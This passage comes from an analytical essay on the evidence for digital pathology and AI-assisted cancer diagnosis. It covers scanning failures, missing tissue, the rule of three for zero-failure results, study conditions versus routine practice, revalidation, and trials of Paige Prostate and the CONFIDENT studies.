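*Overdiagnosis* is harder still to detect because the diagnosis is correct. The pathologist finds a real abnormality that would never have harmed the patient. *Lost in digitization* (Kusta, Rift and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 12 studies and found digital reading no less accurate than glass by the usual measures. None of the studies explicitly reported how much overdiagnosis there was, so the review concluded that its extent is unknown. An expert panel can't measure it, because the panel will confirm a harmless cancer as readily as a dangerous one.

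Algorithms that find very small tumours make the question more pressing. *An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting* (Browning, Colling and colleagues, 2026) describes a biopsy that a pathologist in an English hospital intended to report as benign. Paige Prostate flagged a tiny area, and the final diagnosis was cancer of the lowest grade. The man went on active surveillance (regular monitoring instead of treatment). The finding may have given him early warning of a cancer that will grow, or it may lead to years of tests for one that never would.

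Only later patient outcomes can settle such questions. In *Digital Pathology Using Primary Case Sign-Out*, a rapid review for Canada's health technology agency, Edge and Grobelna found two studies that compared readings with outcomes, which requires no reference diagnosis. In 1,675 breast cancers, tumour grade was strongly associated with survival whether pathologists assigned it on glass or on screen. In meningiomas, some features predicted recurrence slightly better when pathologists assessed them on screen, but the difference could have been due to chance. However, all these patients already had a tumour diagnosis, so the studies can't reveal cancers that pathologists missed.

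### Failures that never reach the reader

Staff in the Philips trial removed bad images before anyone read them. Of 3,390 slides, 211 (6.2%) failed the first scan, and the paper gives reasons for 202 of these. The scanner flagged 77, for instance because it detected no tissue or no label. A person caught the other 125, of which 70 had problems such as ink, debris or breakage, 54 were out of focus and one had missing tissue. Fifty slides failed again on the second scan, and staff could scan a slide up to five times. They dropped eight of the 2,000 cases, two of them because the scanner detected no tissue.

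The trial's 4.9% rate of major discordance on screen is therefore the rate for images that had passed inspection. A laboratory's risk in routine work is roughly

discordance with good images + (share of cases in which a bad image reaches the pathologist × chance that it changes the diagnosis).

The trial estimates only the first term. To see how much the second could matter, suppose that a laboratory has nobody to catch those 125 bad images, that each belongs to a different case, and that one in 20 leads to a wrong diagnosis. That would add about six wrong diagnoses in 1,992 cases, or 0.3 percentage points, compared with the 0.4-point difference the trial measured between screen and glass. The one in 20 is a guess, and it may be too high, since pathologists usually notice a blurred image and ask for another.

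Some laboratories do leave most of this checking to the pathologist. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Quality Assessment of Histopathology Whole-Slide Images within a Clinical Workflow* describes one in Oxford where staff had time for only a simple check, so almost all image faults went undetected until diagnosis. For three weeks in 2023, the laboratory ran software called PathProfiler on new genitourinary slides. It flagged 26 of 574 prostate biopsy images, and a specialist judged 14 bad enough to need action. All 26 improved after one or two rescans. The software was much less useful for large surgical specimens, on which its developers had not trained it. It flagged 49 of those images, and the specialist found no significant fault in 39.

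Pathologists can see when a digital slide is blurred, but they usually can't tell that tissue is missing from it. *Potential quality pitfalls of digitalized whole slide image of breast pathology* (Atallah, Toss and colleagues, 2021) compared 40,160 breast images with the glass slides. Among the 22,160 images from routine work, 19% lacked some of the tissue. The missing part was almost always pale fat, but in 1,760 images it included small normal ducts or lobules. The scan of one antibody-stained slide left out a few invasive cancer cells lying in fat. No final diagnosis changed, and nothing was missing from the scans of 185 needle biopsies. Stricter quality checks cut the rate of failed scans from 20% to 2% but did not significantly change how often tissue was missing.

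Atallah and colleagues consider it impractical to insist on complete images, and point out that pathologists already accept glass slides that lack some of the tissue in the wax block. Liron Pantanowitz disagrees. In an article by Albert in CAP Today, he asks who would want to rely on a system that can't fully capture close to a fifth of breast slides. The comparison with the wax block seems to understate the problem with scanning. The tissue missing from a glass slide depends mostly on where the blade cut the block, but scanners tend to miss small and pale tissue, and some breast cancers grow as scattered cells in fat.

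Investigators also remove difficult slides on purpose. Of the 13 diagnostic studies that Edge and Grobelna examined, three excluded cases before scanning. *AI for pathologists*, a 2026 test of a lymph node algorithm on 172 slides, left out cases with equivocal diagnoses and slides with artefacts, necrosis or poor staining, all of which a laboratory has to handle in its daily work.

### When no failures turn up

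If a study finds no failures of some kind, the true rate could still be above zero. Suppose each case has a probability *p* of failing. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately 3 ÷ *n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. If the true rate were higher than 3 ÷ *n*, the study would have had more than a 95% chance of finding at least one failure.

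| Cases without a failure | Highest plausible rate | Failures a year in a laboratory with 50,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5%, or 1 in 20 | up to 2,500 |
| 2,000 | 0.15%, or 1 in 667 | up to 75 |
| 100,000 | 0.003%, or 1 in 33,000 | 1 or 2 |

The same rule applies to the missing breast tissue. None of the 4,268 incomplete images led to a changed diagnosis, so the true rate of changed diagnoses could be as high as one in 1,400. The 185 needle biopsies with complete images are weaker evidence. Up to 1.6% of such biopsies could still have tissue missing from their images, and any loss matters more because each biopsy contains so little tissue.

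Only cases in which the failure could have occurred count toward *n*. The Philips trial's perfect result for the appendix came from only ten cases. With so few, the exact formula is better than the shortcut, and it gives an upper limit of 26% on the failure rate. Having four pathologists read each case adds little if the problem lies in the slide or the scan.

CONFIDENT-B acknowledges that an algorithm that missed none of 24 micrometastases could still miss one in 1,000. By the exact formula, even no misses in 24 would be compatible with a miss rate as high as 12%. The algorithm actually missed one, which the investigators set aside because cauterisation had damaged the tissue there. With that miss counted, the study's own confidence interval extends to a miss rate of 21%.

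The rule also works only if someone would have noticed a failure. If both readings miss the same tumours, or a technician removes bad scans before the study begins, the failure count stays at zero however common the problem is.

### Reading for a study and reading for a patient

Readers in the Philips trial averaged 84 seconds per case on screen and 78 on glass, and no patient was waiting for the diagnosis. In practice, an unsure pathologist would order a stain or ask a colleague before signing. The trial's readers could do neither, so it probably overstates how often either method leads to a wrong report. *Validation of Digital Cytology for Primary Diagnosis* makes a similar point about its own errors. Its investigators had encouraged readers to give a definite diagnosis without further tests, and three of the four pathologists had never reported cytology on a screen before.

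Other study conditions make pathologists look more accurate than they would be in routine work. Nobody interrupts them with calls about other cases, and they may read more carefully than usual. There is some evidence that pathologists behave differently when they are in a study.

Browning and colleagues evaluated Paige Prostate in stages at three English hospitals. In one stage, pathologists had to commit to a report before they could see the algorithm's output. At one hospital, they labelled 9.2% of biopsies "atypical small acinar proliferation" (a few suspicious glands that fall short of a cancer diagnosis) during this stage, compared with 5.9% before the algorithm was introduced and 3.9% later, when they could see its output throughout. The investigators suggest that pathologists may have overthought cases so that the algorithm wouldn't find something they had missed. The drop from 9.2%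 to 3.9% is larger than chance would usually produce (a simple test gives a p-value of about 0.01). But the second hospital's figures hardly changed, at 2.9%, 3.7% and 3.2%, so I wouldn't put much weight on this explanation.

In the biopsy that changed from benign to cancer, the pathologist had already seen the tiny area and was thinking of ordering an antibody stain, but waited because the algorithm would come next. Browning and colleagues say that without the algorithm, the pathologist would have requested the stain. The algorithm therefore gets credit for a correction that the pathologist would probably have made alone.

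In the Utrecht study, pathologists knew that a stain would follow whenever they found nothing. The investigators accept that pathologists might look harder without that backup, so the 56% sensitivity may understate what they can do.

None of these studies measured the same pathologists' errors under both study conditions and routine work. The difference in error rate between glass and screen probably carries over to practice better than either rate alone, because most study conditions affect both methods alike. This argument is weaker for algorithms, because pathologists who know they will have an algorithm's help may read differently from those who don't.

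### Changes after the study

Evans and colleagues define a validation as covering one intended use and setting, so a laboratory that changes either has to reconsider whether the old result still holds.

Small changes to a scanner's settings can affect whether it captures all the tissue on a slide. Atallah and colleagues scanned slides on one machine at two tissue-detection settings. The faster setting took one to two minutes per slide and missed fat, while the slower one took three to four minutes and missed nothing. *Measuring digital pathology throughput and tissue dropouts*, a comparison using 212 slides, also found differences between one scanner's default and optimised settings. A technician who speeds up a scanner to clear a backlog could therefore undo part of a validation without changing anything the pathologist can see.

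In Munich, pathologists tried the system on 210 cases before the formal validation. In response to their comments, the digital team made zooming faster, changed how the viewer displays slides and preset the size of the field used for counting dividing cells. *An equivalency and efficiency study for one year digital pathology* reports that the department now revalidates when software updates or new functions arrive, following a modular approach from the German pathologists' association. This seems right, because repeating a full study after every update would soon persuade a laboratory to stop updating. A proportionate scheme might look like this:

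| What changed | What might go wrong | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner settings or software | Missing tissue, blur | Rescan a fixed set of slides and compare the images with the glass |
| Stain or tissue preparation | Different colours, new algorithm errors | Review newly scanned slides and run the algorithm on them |
| Monitor or viewing software | Lost detail, wrong field size for counts | Read cases that depend on fine detail or counting |
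| Algorithm version | Different flags or grades | Run both versions on archived slides and examine every changed result |
| Scanner model or type of specimen | Any of these | Run a new validation with paired readings |

Stains fade, so the laboratory should keep the original scans of its fixed set as well as the glass. It should also repeat the checks on a schedule, since staff may not regard a new batch of stain as a change.

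### Monitoring routine work

A laboratory can find missing tissue only by comparing the scan with the glass. *Best Practice Recommendations for the Implementation of a Digital Pathology Workflow*, from a European digital pathology society, explains that many scanners take a low-resolution photograph of the whole slide before the detailed scan. Staff can compare this photograph with the scan. The 212-slide study did this more systematically by overlaying a separate photograph of each glass slide on its scan. Staff can also help prevent missing tissue when they cut up the specimen. CAP's *Practical Tips to Assist Implementation of Whole Slide Imaging* (2025) warns that an oversized piece of tissue can extend beyond the area the scanner can cover.

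Checking a sample of slides can find common faults but is likely to miss rare ones. In Munich, the scanning team reviews two slides from every rack, or about 10%. If the scanner cut off tissue on one slide in 1,000, a month's 20,635 slides would include about 21 such slides, and the team would see about two of them. Software can check every slide. One scanning operation described in CAP Today handles more than 3,000 slides a day. Its software checks each image for focus, tissue coverage and stitching errors, and people review the images it flags. Many laboratories do much less. In a survey of 19 European centres, fewer than half had defined quality control for digital reporting and display (Wighton, 2025, *How Good is Quality Control in Digital Pathology?*).

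The laboratory can also track how often pathologists defer a digital case to glass. A sudden rise may point to a faulty scanner or a new stain. A fall is harder to interpret, because pathologists may have grown more skilled or less careful.

Amended reports, which correct a diagnosis after the patient's doctor has received it, are closer to actual harm. *An Analysis of Diagnostic Discrepancies* describes an audit in Wigan and Salford that used the minutes of departmental discrepancy meetings from April 2022 to March 2024. Its aims were to measure discrepancies as a share of all cases, identify the specialties they came from and find out whether existing safeguards had caught them before they affected patients. A department going digital could collect the same figures before and after the switch.

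Detecting a change in these figures takes many cases, though. If a department normally amends 0.5% of its reports, it needs about 6,200 cases before the switch and as many after it to have a 90% chance of detecting a rise to 1%. For a rise to 0.6%, it needs about 115,000 in each period. Amended reports also include only the errors that someone noticed. To look for the rest, a department can pick finished digital cases at random, including benign ones, and have a colleague read the glass slides without seeing the report.

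### Staged adoption in three English hospitals

Browning and colleagues' study, Articulate Pro, followed 1,613 prostate biopsy cases over about two years from June 2022. In the first stage, pathologists worked as usual. In the second, they finished each case, including any stains and second opinions, and locked their report before looking at the algorithm's output. If the report and the output differed in specified ways, another pathologist helped settle the diagnosis before the report went out. In the last stage, pathologists could consult the algorithm at any point.

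The locked reports show that the algorithm changed a real diagnosis in 21 of 386 cases (5.4%), and 19 of those changes were to the tumour's grade. Local panels judged that five of the changes (1.3% of cases) could have affected the patient's management. With so few, the true rate could be from about 0.4% to 3%. The second pathologist knew what the first had written, as in normal practice, so the two opinions weren't independent.

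In the last stage, pathologists ordered antibody stains in far fewer cases than at the start.

| | Cases with stains before | Cases with stains after |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 38.9% | 24.1% |
| Hospital B | 25.7% | 14.0% |
| Hospital C | 40.0% | 20.7% |

Omitting the stains saves money and time if they were unnecessary, but the study can't confirm that they were, because nobody stained the remaining biopsies to look for missed cancers. The study calculated the algorithm's sensitivity, 95% to 100% in this stage, against final reports by pathologists who had seen its output. If the algorithm missed a cancer and the pathologist agreed, the case counted as a correct negative.

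The study also shows why laboratories may skip the most informative stage. Hospital C completed only 11 cases with locked reports, then stopped because the data entry and extra reviews took too long. Some of the authors were employees of Paige.

### The CONFIDENT trials

*CONFIDENT trial protocol* sets out a common plan for two trials at University Medical Center Utrecht, in breast and prostate cancer. The laboratory alternated every two weeks between working with and without an algorithm. When pathologists using the algorithm saw no cancer, they still got an antibody stain as a safeguard against missed cancer.

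CONFIDENT-B ran from September 2022 to May 2023 and included 190 lymph node specimens, 100 read with the algorithm and 90 without. Its main measure was how often pathologists needed the stain to find a metastasis. They needed it for 10 of 25 metastases with the algorithm (40%) and 15 of 34 without (44%). The ratio was 0.91, with a 95% interval from 0.47 to 1.65, so there was no clear difference. After adjustment for the size of the metastases, the ratio was 0.68 (0.35 to 0.88), which CONFIDENT-B reports as a significant reduction.

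The adjustment is sensible because isolated tumour cells, the hardest metastases to see, made up 11 of the 25 metastases in the algorithm group and 7 of the 34 in the control group. But the positive result depends on this adjustment. Case mix differed between the two-week blocks, which the investigators had thought very unlikely.

In the algorithm group, the additional stains used as a safety net revealed ten metastases that pathologists had missed, including two micrometastases. The algorithm had outlined one of those two in the colours it uses for weaker suspicion, but the pathologist overlooked it. The published counts therefore don't support UMC Utrecht's statement in a news story that the additional stains had detected no tumour cells and that the algorithm had done its work correctly.

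The hospital has since made the algorithm standard for breast cancer. The investigators propose dropping the stain when the pathologist and the algorithm both detect nothing, except in patients who had drug treatment before surgery. They estimate this would save €7,500 to €12,500 per 100 specimens, compared with €1,500 to €3,500 if the stain is kept. But the laboratory would lose its only way of finding out what it misses. Staining a random tenth of the negative specimens would preserve most of the saving and still give a running estimate of how much is missed.

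The prostate trial, CONFIDENT-P, included 82 patients and 237 slides. Flach, van Dooijeweert and colleagues (2025), in *Prospective Clinical Implementation of Paige Prostate Detect Artificial Intelligence Assistance*, report that the algorithm reduced stain use per detected cancer by 45% when counted by patient and 59% when counted by slide. It did not save reading time. The median was 139 seconds per slide with the algorithm and 112 without, a difference that could be due to chance. The reduction in stains is hard to attribute to the algorithm alone, because pathologists in the control group stained slides routinely, while those with the algorithm requested stains only as needed. A third group, ordering stains as needed without the algorithm, would have separated the algorithm's effect from the effect of ordering fewer stains by default.

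Neither Utrecht trial randomised individual patients, and both used stains as the main outcome. Articulate Pro had no randomised comparison, and Browning and colleagues say they did not design it to assess metastases or deaths from cancer.

### The case against waiting

It would be unfair to demand proof that digital reading is safe while assuming that reading glass slides is. In the Philips trial, 4.6% of glass readings had a major discordance with the original report. Digital reading also sometimes exposes mistakes in the original report. In Munich's validation of 420 cases, five digital diagnoses differed seriously from the original, and in one of them the original report had omitted an inflammation.

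Delay can also harm patients. *Digital Pathology Allows for Global Second Opinions for Urologic Malignancies* cites a head and neck service where a second opinion took about 70 hours when glass slides had to travel and under three hours digitally. When the experts later re-read 57 of those cases on glass, they found five minor differences and no major ones. In Utrecht, according to *Being fully digital*, average turnaround fell from 6.16 days to 5.73 in the year after the laboratory switched to screens. Turnaround fell by almost two days for the most complex cases but rose slightly for the two simplest categories. In Articulate Pro, reports came out about 30 hours sooner at one hospital after it started using the algorithm, with no clear change at the other two.

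These are mostly before-and-after comparisons, so other changes may have contributed, and nobody measured whether faster answers improved patients' outcomes. Still, a hospital that has to send difficult slides to a specialist in another city probably does benefit. A hospital with a specialist on site benefits much less and can more easily wait for better evidence.
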